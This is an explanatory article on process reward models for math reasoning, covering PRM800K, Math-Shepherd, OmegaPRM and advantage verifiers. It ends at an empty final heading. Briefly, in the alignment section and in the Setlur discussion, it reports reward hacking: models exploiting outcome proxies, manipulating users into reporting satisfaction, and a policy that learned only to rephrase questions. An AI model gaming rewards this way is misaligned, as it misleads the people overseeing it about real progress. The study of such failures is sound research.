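# Process reward models in 2024: Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM and automated step supervision

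## Step-by-step scoring and the cost of human labels

A process reward model (PRM) scores a language model's solution to a problem one step at a time. The older outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score, an estimate of the chance that the final answer is right. Researchers use both kinds to pick the best of several attempts at a problem and to provide rewards when they train a language model further. Most of the early work was on school and competition mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In 2023, OpenAI trained a PRM on about 800,000 step labels from human annotators. Much of the work that followed in 2024 aimed to produce step labels without human annotators.

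### Why score the steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does far better on multi-step problems when it writes out its working. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues found that a model trained to give only the final answer to grade-school math problems was 5.2% accurate, compared with 20.6% when the working was included.

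Suppose Mia buys three boxes of 12 pens, gives 8 away and shares the rest equally among four friends. To find how many pens each friend gets, a model might write "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 8 = 28", then "28 ÷ 4 = 7". Each of these segments is a step. Researchers call the model that writes the solutions the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The policy chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can produce many different solutions to one problem. It can also continue an unfinished solution, say from "36 − 8 = 28", to a final answer. Such a continuation is called a rollout.

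The cheap way to grade a solution is to compare its final answer with the known one, but this has two weaknesses. If the correct answer is 7 and the model answers 9, the check does not show which step failed. A model can also reach 7 through bad reasoning: one box holds 12 pens, 12 − 8 = 4, add the 3 boxes, 4 + 3 = 7. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) published a real example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Asked about a man who uses 6 face masks a day and needs enough for two days, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and got the correct 12. The weakness has persisted since then, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) criticizes mathematics benchmarks on the same grounds when they check only the final answer.

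Both gaps in an ORM come from its training data. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect only by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. They acknowledged that this labels flawed reasoning as correct when it happens to reach the right answer. A PRM instead needs a label for every step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which the model takes the problem and the solution up to step t as input and outputs a score r between 0 and 1. If the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training minimises −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], which grows as the score moves away from the label.

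### Choosing among sampled solutions

A policy gives different solutions on different tries, so one way to raise accuracy is to sample many and choose among them. Majority vote picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for written reasoning, and many papers call it self-consistency. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. A weighted vote adds up the reward scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

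Best-of-N and the weighted vote need one score per solution, but a PRM returns one per step. Multiplying the step scores treats them as probabilities and estimates the chance that every step is right. Taking the minimum instead scores a solution by its worst step. Here are five possible solutions to the pen problem, in the order the policy sampled them, with invented PRM scores in brackets.

| Solution | Steps and scores | Answer | Product | Minimum |
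|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 (0.9); 36 ÷ 4 = 9 (0.3) | 9 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 × 12 = 36 (0.9); 36 − 8 = 28 (0.9); 28 ÷ 4 = 7 (0.9) | 7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 × 12 = 36 (0.9); the 8 pens do not matter (0.2); 36 ÷ 4 = 9 (0.5) | 9 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 × 12 + 8 = 44 (0.8); 44 ÷ 4 = 11 (0.95) | 11 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 12 − 8 = 4 (0.4); 4 + 3 = 7 (0.3) | 7 | 0.12 | 0.3 |

The answers 9 and 7 have two votes each, so majority vote returns 9 if ties go to the answer that came up first. Best-of-N on the products returns 11, because 0.76 is slightly higher than 0.73. The weighted vote adds up the products for each answer (0.36 for 9, 0.85 for 7, 0.76 for 11) and returns the correct answer, 7, but only because the total for 7 includes solution 5, whose reasoning is nonsense. Best-of-N also returns 7 if it uses the minimum instead of the product. Solution 2 lost to solution 4 on the product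 only because it has three scores to multiply and solution 4 has two.

The more solutions a policy samples, the more likely it is that at least one, like solution 4, is wrong in a way the reward model misses. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall.

### The test problems

Cobbe and colleagues also published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), is much harder. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each solution puts its final answer in a marked box, so a program can find and grade it. The best model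 tested got 6.9% on average. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

MATH500 is a random subset of 500 of the test problems. OpenAI created it by moving the other 4,500 into its training data for the project described below. Later papers adopted the same 500; *Math-Shepherd* (2023) did so to save computation. The evaluation company Vals AI lists a top score of 96.4% on its *MATH 500* page as of January 2026 and no longer runs the test on new models. The MATH500 percentages from 2023 and 2024 are still useful for comparing methods on the same policy.

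### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

Before May 2023, there was little evidence for using step labels. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found nearly the same final-answer error on GSM8K whether an ORM (14.8%) or a PRM (14.1%) chose among 96 samples. That month, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels.

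Their policy was a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, fine-tuned (trained further) to put each step on its own line. Human labellers read its solutions to MATH problems and labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and moves the solution forward. A negative step is wrong or unreasonable. A neutral step is doubtful, for example because it is valid but makes no progress, or because it is subtly misleading. The conference version of the paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024), describes the working conditions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer. To join the main phase, they had to label 30 trial questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. In that phase, they stopped labelling each solution at its first negative step.

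To avoid spending labellers' time on solutions with obvious mistakes, the team looked for "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current PRM scored highly but whose final answer was wrong. Unless the automatic grader made an error, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so a human label is sure to be informative. The researchers sent the highest-scoring ones to the labellers, retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated this over ten rounds. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. It also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers. Only 13% of the solutions from the main phase end in a correct answer, although 74% of the labelled steps are correct. OpenAI publicly released the filtered dataset, PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions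 to 12,000 problems.

The policy wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 held-out problems. The PRM's top choice had the right answer on 78.2% of them, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's and 69.6% for majority vote. The PRM's lead over the ORM widened as the number of samples grew. Lightman and colleagues combined the step scores by taking either their product or their minimum, and counted neutral steps as either good or bad. These choices made little difference, with all four versions scoring between 77.4% and 78.2%. The three methods ranked in the same order on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that could not have been in the models' training data. The PRM scored 72.9% on these, the ORM 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%.

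The two reward models learned from different solutions, so this is not quite a clean comparison of step labels with answer labels. The ORM was trained on a random sample about ten times as large as the PRM's hand-picked set. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which small reward models all learned from the same solutions, with the large PRM providing labels in place of humans. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. An ORM also did better when the large PRM judged whole solutions than when a program checked the answers, so right answers from wrong reasoning probably account for part of the ORM's disadvantage. Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to credit assignment, a term from reinforcement learning. A model trained only on labels for whole solutions has to infer where a wrong one failed. On hard problems, most attempts contain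 an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" label carries little information.

The OpenAI team attributes the DeepMind result to scale. Uesato and colleagues had labels on only 1,560 solutions, and a little step supervision also did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision in OpenAI's small-scale runs. The DeepMind team found another possible reason in its data. The ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. On easy arithmetic, it seems an ORM may learn much of what a PRM is meant to learn.

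### The argument from alignment

Lightman and colleagues also argued that scoring steps makes models safer by helping with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Outcomes are only a proxy for good behaviour, and a model rewarded for outcomes may learn to exploit the proxy. Step scores reward reasoning that people have approved, which also makes it more likely that people can follow the reasoning. They also noted that safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, and that developers under pressure to ship the most capable model may reject such methods. In this case the safer method also performed better, so the tax was negative, "at least in the math domain", according to OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023).

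The experiments support the claim about performance, showing that a PRM picks right answers more often. They do not test whether a model rewarded for each step reasons more honestly, because the team deliberately did not train the policy against the PRM. Uesato and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the argument, warned that written steps need not reflect what happens inside the network. They also thought mathematics an unusually forgiving case, because a wrong step there tends to spoil the answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, for instance when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. If they are right, step labels would be most useful in fields where nobody had yet collected them.

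### What the labels cost

Step labels were hard to obtain even in mathematics. For grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidate annotators after a qualification test and later discarded the training labels from four of them. Lightman and colleagues could not afford to repeat their human labelling to check their own design choices, so they used a PRM in place of the human labellers in the second experiment. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies the supply of step labels as the main bottleneck in building PRMs.

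PRM800K was free to use, but every solution in it came from one GPT-4-based policy working on one dataset. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) trained a PRM on it to judge solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, and found the data "largely ineffective". Even plain best-of-N found solutions that fooled the PRM. The researchers guessed that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's. They judged a new round of human labelling too expensive and computed step labels from rollouts instead.

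*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) says human labels have the advantage of not tying a PRM to one policy. The verdict on a step does not depend on the policy, since "36 − 8 = 28" is correct whichever model wrote it or will continue from it. But a PRM also has to detect the mistakes that a given policy makes, and it learns those from the solutions in its training data. A laboratory relying on human labels could therefore expect to hire and screen experts again to get a reliable PRM for a new model or subject.

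## Labels from sampled completions: Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM

In December 2023, researchers from Peking University, three other universities and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released Math-Shepherd, a PRM that needed no human step labels. They judged a step by "its potential to deduce the correct answer", which they estimated by having a language model finish the solution from that step several times. A program can do this for any problem with a known answer. The resulting labels estimate how often one particular model reaches the correct answer from a step, whereas OpenAI's labellers had judged whether the step itself was right.

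### From rollouts to labels

To label a step, Math-Shepherd cuts the solution off after it and gives the problem and the partial solution to a model called the completer. The completer samples N rollouts, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. If m of the N rollouts are right, the step's label y is one of these:

- hard label: y = 1 if m ≥ 1, and y = 0 if m = 0
- soft label: y = m / N

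Hard and soft labels are both Monte Carlo labels, named after the technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling. In Math-Shepherd's example, a polynomial p(x) of degree 4 with leading coefficient 1 has 1, 2 and 3 among its roots, and the task is to find p(0) + p(4). The solution begins by writing p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r). Two of three rollouts from this step reach the right answer, 24, and the other gives 20. The hard label is 1 because at least one rollout is correct, and the soft label is 2/3, the fraction of rollouts that are correct.

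To build the training set, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer, an open mathematics model called LLemma-7B, wrote eight rollouts from each step. The team trained the PRM on hard labels for convenience, since a language model can learn to predict two possible labels as it predicts any other token.

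### Two kinds of wrong label

A rollout that starts from a wrong step can still succeed, because the completer may correct the mistake. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, give an example in which the sixth step contains an obvious error and some rollouts still reach the right answer. Every rollout from a correct step can also fail if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer.

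If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula to a wrong step from which 10% of rollouts still reach the correct answer, and to a correct step from which only 5% do.

| Chance that the hard label is wrong | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step, 10% of rollouts succeed | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
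| Sound step, 5% of rollouts succeed | 81% | 66% | 4% |

Increasing the number of rollouts, N, makes the sound step more likely to get a good label but also makes the wrong step almost certain to get one, so no value of N prevents both errors.

Increasing N does not cause this problem for soft labels, since extra rollouts only bring the label closer to the true success rate. But here the wrong step would still score higher on average than the sound one, at 0.10 against 0.05. The success rate also depends on the difficulty of the problem and the skill of the completer. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the success rate after a step by the success rate from the problem alone, and label the step bad if the ratio is 0.5 or less.

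Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found both errors when they ran four completers on solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The completers tended to place that step too early on problems they rarely solved. When the stronger completers placed it too late, it was mostly on problems they usually solved, because they could recover from a wrong step. A better completer therefore reduces the first error but can increase the second. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this dependence on the sampling model a fundamental limitation of the method. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), "good" labels are least trustworthy when they rest on only one or two successful completions. Hard labels treat these steps the same as steps with eight successes out of eight.

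### How good were Math-Shepherd's labels?

The Math-Shepherd team labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and compared their labels with the hard labels. With Meta's LLaMA2-70B as the completer and N = 4, the two agreed on 86% of steps. Agreement fell as N grew further, which the team attributed to wrong steps getting good labels, while soft labels moved steadily closer to the human ones. Two older automatic methods, which compare each step with a reference solution, reached at most 75.6%.

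This check is small, with a sampling error of about five points either side of the 86%. It also overstates the accuracy of the labels used in training. The checked labels came from LLaMA2-70B with four rollouts, while the training labels came from LLemma-7B, a model a tenth of the size, with eight. Most of the training solutions were for the harder MATH problems, for which the team reported no such check. The completer had also seen the checked questions in training, and when the team removed them from its training data, its labels matched the human ones markedly less well. Labels will probably be worse for problems that the completer has never seen.

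### Picking solutions with Math-Shepherd

The PRM was still useful for selecting solutions. The team sampled 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem from three policies, all fine-tuned on MetaMATH, an expanded set of training problems. Math-Shepherd scored each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives the percentage of problems each method got right.

| Policy | Majority vote | ORM, best-of-256 | Math-Shepherd, best-of-256 | Math-Shepherd, weighted vote |
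|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The ORM and the PRM learned from the same pool of sampled solutions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's main one. The PRM scored higher in every case, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The 1.7-point gap, for DeepSeek, amounts to eight or nine of the 500 problems and would be weak evidence on its own. On GSM8K the PRM led the ORM by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, consistent with what Uesato and colleagues had found on the same problems.

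LLaMA2-70B gained the most, perhaps partly because its reward model was based on a model that was better at mathematics. Math-Shepherd built its MATH reward models from LLemma-34B, which beats LLaMA2-70B on MATH500 when both use majority vote. In the reverse case, a 7-billion-parameter PRM choosing among a 70-billion-parameter policy's solutions did worse than majority vote.

Math-Shepherd also tested its reward models on a Hungarian national final exam with 33 questions worth a total of 100 points. LLemma-34B scored 46 without selection, 54 when the ORM chose among 256 solutions, and 63 when the PRM did.

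### The comparison with PRM800K

With LLaMA2-70B as the policy, Math-Shepherd also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. This doesn't show that Monte Carlo labels are better than human ones, because the datasets differed in other ways. By the team's count, Math-Shepherd's dataset was four times the size of PRM800K. Its solutions also came from smaller open models, and were much more like those the PRM had to score than the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were. The team gives both explanations and says that the effect of the noise in its labels is "still undetermined".

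Later comparisons on other policies did not reproduce Math-Shepherd's advantage over PRM800K. Luo and colleagues used PRMs trained on the two datasets to weight votes among solutions by two Google models, Gemini Pro and Gemma 2 27B. With each model, the two PRMs' MATH500 scores were within half a point of each other. Sun and colleagues trained a PRM on each dataset from the same small base model and tested them on policies that had not generated either dataset's solutions. On solutions by Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, the PRM800K version reached 56.2% on MATH500 and the Math-Shepherd version 48.8%, below the 51.6% of majority vote. With the smallest Gemma 2 model, the PRM800K version led by 1.2 points. Much of Math-Shepherd's original advantage thus seems to come from training on solutions similar to those it scored. This still favors automatic labels, because new ones are easy to make for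 a new policy.

### MiPS and the choice of label

In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method at Google and the University of California, San Diego. They called it model-induced process supervision (MiPS) and trained on soft labels. A third variant, ER-PRM, uses entropy regularisation, deriving the step reward from an objective that also keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

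The MiPS experiments show that the type of label affects how best to combine the step scores. A correct early step may have a soft label of 0.3 because the policy often makes mistakes later. Scoring a solution by its minimum step score therefore penalises it for mistakes that occur only in the sampled completions. Wang and colleagues preferred the maximum, which rewards a solution for containing at least one step from which success looks nearly certain. Hard labels tend to overrate steps instead, so a low score is more informative than it would be with soft labels, and a high score is less so.

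They tested this on GSM8K with three 7-billion-parameter models. Soft labels with the maximum beat Math-Shepherd's combination, hard labels with the minimum, by 1.1 to 2.3 points. Soft labels with the minimum did worse than both. Math-Shepherd had reported no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels, but it scored solutions by the minimum, which may have hidden the benefit of soft labels.

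The MiPS team also found that including the scores of early steps often reduced accuracy. The completer has more chances to go wrong when most of the solution is still unwritten, so its success rate is a less reliable measure of whether the step is correct. On MATH, the MiPS model beat an ORM by about four points but did not match majority voting. The team suspects this is because they had to use a smaller model for the judge than for the policy.

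### OmegaPRM's search for the first error

Math-Shepherd and MiPS both sample rollouts after every step, which takes a lot of computation for long solutions. In June 2024, Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google published OmegaPRM, which is designed to get more labels from the same computation. Lightman and colleagues had trained on labels only up to the first wrong step, so Luo and colleagues set out to find that step quickly in solutions with a wrong final answer.

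OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first error in a solution. The algorithm samples rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. In the paper's example, rollouts succeed at a rate of 0.25 after step 4 and 0.5 after step 6, so the search moves to later steps each time. The rate after step 7 is 0, so the algorithm identifies step 7 as the first error after three checks. For a solution of M steps with k rollouts per check, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM.

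The search assumes that no rollout recovers from an error and that at least one succeeds from every sound partial solution. Suppose step 3 is wrong, but 10% of rollouts from step 4 still reach the right answer. With eight rollouts, there is a 57% chance that at least one succeeds, in which case the algorithm looks for the error in the wrong half of the solution. A lucky rollout in Math-Shepherd distorts one step's label, but here it can misdirect the whole search. To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each training question and dropped questions where all 32 were right or all were wrong.

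OmegaPRM aims to cut each solution into about 16 pieces, which can start and end anywhere, instead of using fixed steps such as lines. It stops searching when a piece is short enough.

### A tree of stored rollouts

OmegaPRM stores the rollouts from each check in a tree so that it can reuse them. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch from it is a step or a run of steps. If two of eight rollouts after step 4 succeed, the other six are new wrong solutions that share the first four steps. The next binary search can start from a stored rollout, and OmegaPRM runs at most 100 searches per question. This design comes from Monte Carlo tree search, the method DeepMind's AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go.

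The algorithm has to decide which stored rollout to search next. For a rollout r from a partial solution s, it computes

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) · β^(len(r)/L)

where MC(s) is the share of rollouts from s that succeed and len(r) is the length of r in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. A 250-token rollout from the point after step 6 in the example, where MC(s) = 0.5, gets 0.5^0.5 × 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.67. From the point after step 4, where MC(s) = 0.25, a rollout of the same length gets 0.56. The rule thus favours short wrong solutions that start from a promising position. Luo and colleagues took the idea from OpenAI's practice of sending convincing wrong answers to its labellers.

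To avoid returning repeatedly to the same part of the tree, the algorithm adds an exploration bonus to Q and picks the rollout with the highest sum. The bonus for a partial solution s is 0.125 × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to s). After 16 total visits, the bonus is 0.5 for a partial solution with no visits and 0.125 for one with three.

*MM-PRM* (2025), which applied OmegaPRM's method to mathematics problems with images, states that tree search produces more stable labels than Math-Shepherd's method. But OmegaPRM and Math-Shepherd both use eight rollouts per estimate, so a single OmegaPRM estimate is just as noisy.

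### OmegaPRM's two headline results

The abstract reports that OmegaPRM raised Gemini Pro's score on MATH from 51% to 69.4%. The 51% is for one solution per problem, and the 69.4% is for a PRM-weighted vote among 64 solutions. A plain majority vote among 64 solutions gets 67.2%, so voting accounts for 16.2 of the 18.4 points and the PRM for 2.2, or 11 of the 500 problems. Gemma 2 27B gained more from the PRM, going from 54.7% with majority vote to 58.2%.

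These gains are modest, but the other datasets did no better. PRM800K added 0.4 points for Gemini Pro, and Math-Shepherd's data added nothing. Labels that Luo and colleagues made with their own Gemini policy by checking every step also added nothing, so unfamiliar solutions can't fully explain the other datasets' poor results. They do not give the size of this dataset, so OmegaPRM's lead may come from more labels or better ones.

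OmegaPRM's other main result is a 75-fold gain in efficiency. With the same computing budget, checking every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which the team used 1.5 million for training. Binary search explains only a small part of this gain. Checking every piece of a 16-piece solution with eight rollouts each takes 128 rollouts, while binary search needs about four checks, or 32 rollouts, a fourfold saving. Reusing a stored rollout as the solution to search saves only one more completion. Luo and colleagues credit binary search and reuse together without a breakdown, which leaves a factor of about 19 unexplained. Sun and colleagues measured a much smaller saving with their own version of binary search. It cut the computation needed for labelling by 64% compared with checking steps in order, or a little under threefold, even though it also adjusted the starting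 point and the number of rollouts to the difficulty of the problem.

Luo and colleagues also compared label types on a small test set of steps. A PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of the steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels and 64.2% for one trained on pairs of alternative steps. This agrees with the MiPS results, but Luo and colleagues do not explain how they determined the correct labels for the test steps. If those labels also came from rollouts, the test would partly measure how well each PRM predicts rollouts.

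### The need for known answers

All of these methods need problems whose answers are already known. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that open-ended tasks would need a different approach. Uesato and colleagues expected step labels to matter most in fields where good results can come from bad behaviour. Monte Carlo labels cannot help much there, because they are computed from results.

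Labels from sampled completions also weaken OpenAI's safety argument, which relied on people having approved the reasoning. The nonsensical solution to the pen problem, "12 − 8 = 4; 4 + 3 = 7", ends with a step that a human labeller would have rejected. That step still gets the best possible label, hard or soft, because the answer is right and there is nothing left to complete.

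## Rewarding progress: process advantage verifiers in search and training

Best-of-N and the weighted vote apply a PRM only to finished solutions. A PRM can also score steps during generation to decide which partial solutions to continue, or supply the rewards for training the policy. Both of these uses depend on the scores of individual steps, so what those scores measure matters more.

### Step rewards in Math-Shepherd's training runs

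Math-Shepherd used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for reinforcement learning. This standard algorithm makes a policy more likely to write whatever earned a high reward, but limits how much each update changes the policy. An ORM gives one reward at the end of a solution, while in Math-Shepherd's step-by-step version of PPO, the PRM gives a reward at the end of every step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the policy writes one solution per problem, always choosing the most likely next token.

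| Policy and test set | Before PPO | PPO with ORM | Step-by-step PPO with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

The ORM alone produced more than half of the improvement in every row. On MATH, step rewards added another 1.7 points for Mistral and 0.8 for LLaMA2.

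The PRM was also less useful for choosing solutions after PPO. On Mistral's MATH500 solutions, best-of-256 with the PRM scored 37.3% before PPO, compared with 35.1% for majority vote. After PPO, it scored 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for majority vote. The team attributes this to the original reward model not being good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) at Google and Carnegie Mellon University put the gain from automated PRMs over ORMs at only 1–2% and wrote that this raised "serious doubts over their utility". They thought the step rewards were measuring the wrong thing.

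### Q-values and advantages

The argument uses three quantities from reinforcement learning. Let s be the problem and the steps written so far, and let a be the next step.

- Q^π(s, a), the Q-value, is the chance that policy π reaches the right answer after adding step a to s.
- V^π(s) is the chance of success before π chooses its next step. It equals the average of Q^π(s, a) over the steps π might take.
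- A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of step a.

A soft Monte Carlo label is an estimate of Q. A step's advantage is how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose a policy finishes the pen problem correctly 60% of the time after "3 × 12 = 36" and 90% of the time after "36 − 8 = 28". The second step then has a Q-value of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.3.

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step's reward should be its advantage, which they also call progress. OpenAI and DeepMind had rewarded steps for being correct and relevant, but that may be the wrong criterion for getting more right answers, because a policy may need simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a solution.

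The case against Q-values starts with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, scores the results and keeps only the best. In the paper's example, the beam holds two partial solutions. One possible step from the first lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and one from the second raises it by 0.20. Suppose the chances were initially 0.60 and 0.30. The steps then have Q-values of 0.55 and 0.50, so ranking by Q places the harmful step higher. If another continuation of the first solution also scores above 0.50, the second solution drops out of the beam.

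A policy that had to finish from one of these two points should still choose the first, since 0.55 is higher than 0.50. The argument for using the advantage is that it helps exploration. If every continuation in the beam comes from one starting point, the search cannot detect that another approach was improving quickly. Setlur and colleagues accept that an unlimited beam would remove this problem, and they add the advantage to Q instead of replacing Q with it.

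### Why the policy needs a separate prover

In training, a policy's own advantages add nothing to the outcome reward. A policy-gradient update moves the policy's parameters by the average, over sampled steps, of

∇log π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a)

where ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that makes step a more likely. Replacing Q^π with A^π subtracts V^π(s) times the average of ∇log π(a | s). That average is zero, because the probabilities of all possible next steps always add up to 1. Q-values and advantages therefore produce the same expected update, and rewarding Q^π + αA^π only multiplies it by 1 + α, much as a higher learning rate would. This holds for exact values. With a limited number of samples, estimates of the policy's own advantages can still make the updates less noisy.

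Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress under a second policy, the prover, written μ. They ask how much each step by the policy in training changes the prover's chance of finishing correctly. The resulting "effective reward" is

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

where α sets the weight on progress. The first term keeps the policy's own success as the goal. Without it, training would mainly teach the policy to imitate the prover. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict A^μ.

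The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A prover that almost never or almost always succeeds gives nearly every step an advantage of zero. For example, if a policy restates the question, a strong prover is as likely to solve the problem afterwards as before, so the restatement has zero advantage but a high Q-value. When the team used a strong prover's Q-values as rewards, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

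One way to adjust a prover's strength is to give the policy K attempts and keep the best. If each attempt from a given step succeeds with probability q, and the reward model always identifies a correct answer, best-of-K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table compares two possible next steps, with q = 0.1 and q = 0.3.

| K | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
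|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Both steps start from the same point, so the last column is also the difference between their advantages. This difference doubles with four attempts and almost disappears with 32.

A toy experiment showed the same trend. A small network had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden five-token pattern, and earned the outcome reward only for the complete pattern. With a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 training iterations using the effective reward, which was ten times as sample-efficient as the outcome reward alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong did not help.

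The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. The bound is higher when the prover's advantages vary more across the steps the policy might take, and so distinguish those steps better. It is lower when steps that are good under the prover tend to be bad under the policy. A prover can distinguish steps well and avoid this mismatch even if it is weaker than the policy. The proof assumes exact values for every possible step, in which case it makes no difference whether the reward uses advantages or Q-values. The theorem supports the advice on choosing a prover, but the preference for advantages over Q-values is based on the beam-search argument and the experiments.

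### Search with advantage verifiers

The main experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. To train a PAV, the team sampled solutions from the prover, then ran further rollouts after each step to estimate the prover's chance of success from that point. Sampling more solutions worked better with a small budget, while running more rollouts per step worked better with a larger one.

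The beam search sampled three next steps for each partial solution and ranked them by the effective reward, with best-of-4 as the prover. It was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. The abstract reports a gain in compute efficiency of 1.5 to 5 times, but the body reports 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest, based on the compute needed to match best-of-128. Setlur and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

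Some of the accuracy gain did not need search. On the 9B model, ranking finished solutions by the effective reward beat the ORM by about 4%. Beam search with the PAV was eight times as compute-efficient as beam search with Q^π alone, a comparison that tests the advantage term more directly.

The results also support the advice about provers. For the 2B model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32 at every beam size. When the three Gemma models served as provers for one another, the 27B model did better with the weaker 9B model as its prover than with itself.

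A later study, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), gave less encouraging results for search with an ordinary PRM. It tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family and its matching PRM on 23 problem sets. The same PRM guided the search and chose among finished solutions in best-of-N, so search was compared with a baseline that had equally good scores.

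Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, and no search method beat it. Two versions of beam search reached 71.8% and 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search reached 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the searches generated considerably more tokens. At least one of eight sampled solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the policy often generated a correct answer that the PRM did not pick.

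The PRM's scores were less predictive earlier in a solution, which helps explain the result. They had a correlation of about 0.5 with final-answer correctness near the end of a solution, and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N can rely on the late scores, while beam search has to discard partial solutions based on early ones.

Cinquin and colleagues' finding does not contradict the PAV results, because they did not test an advantage verifier and studied one policy with small search budgets, whereas the Gemma experiments used beams of up to 128. But it points to a likely weakness, since a PAV also has to judge early steps, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the trained verifier limit their method.

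### Training with advantage verifiers

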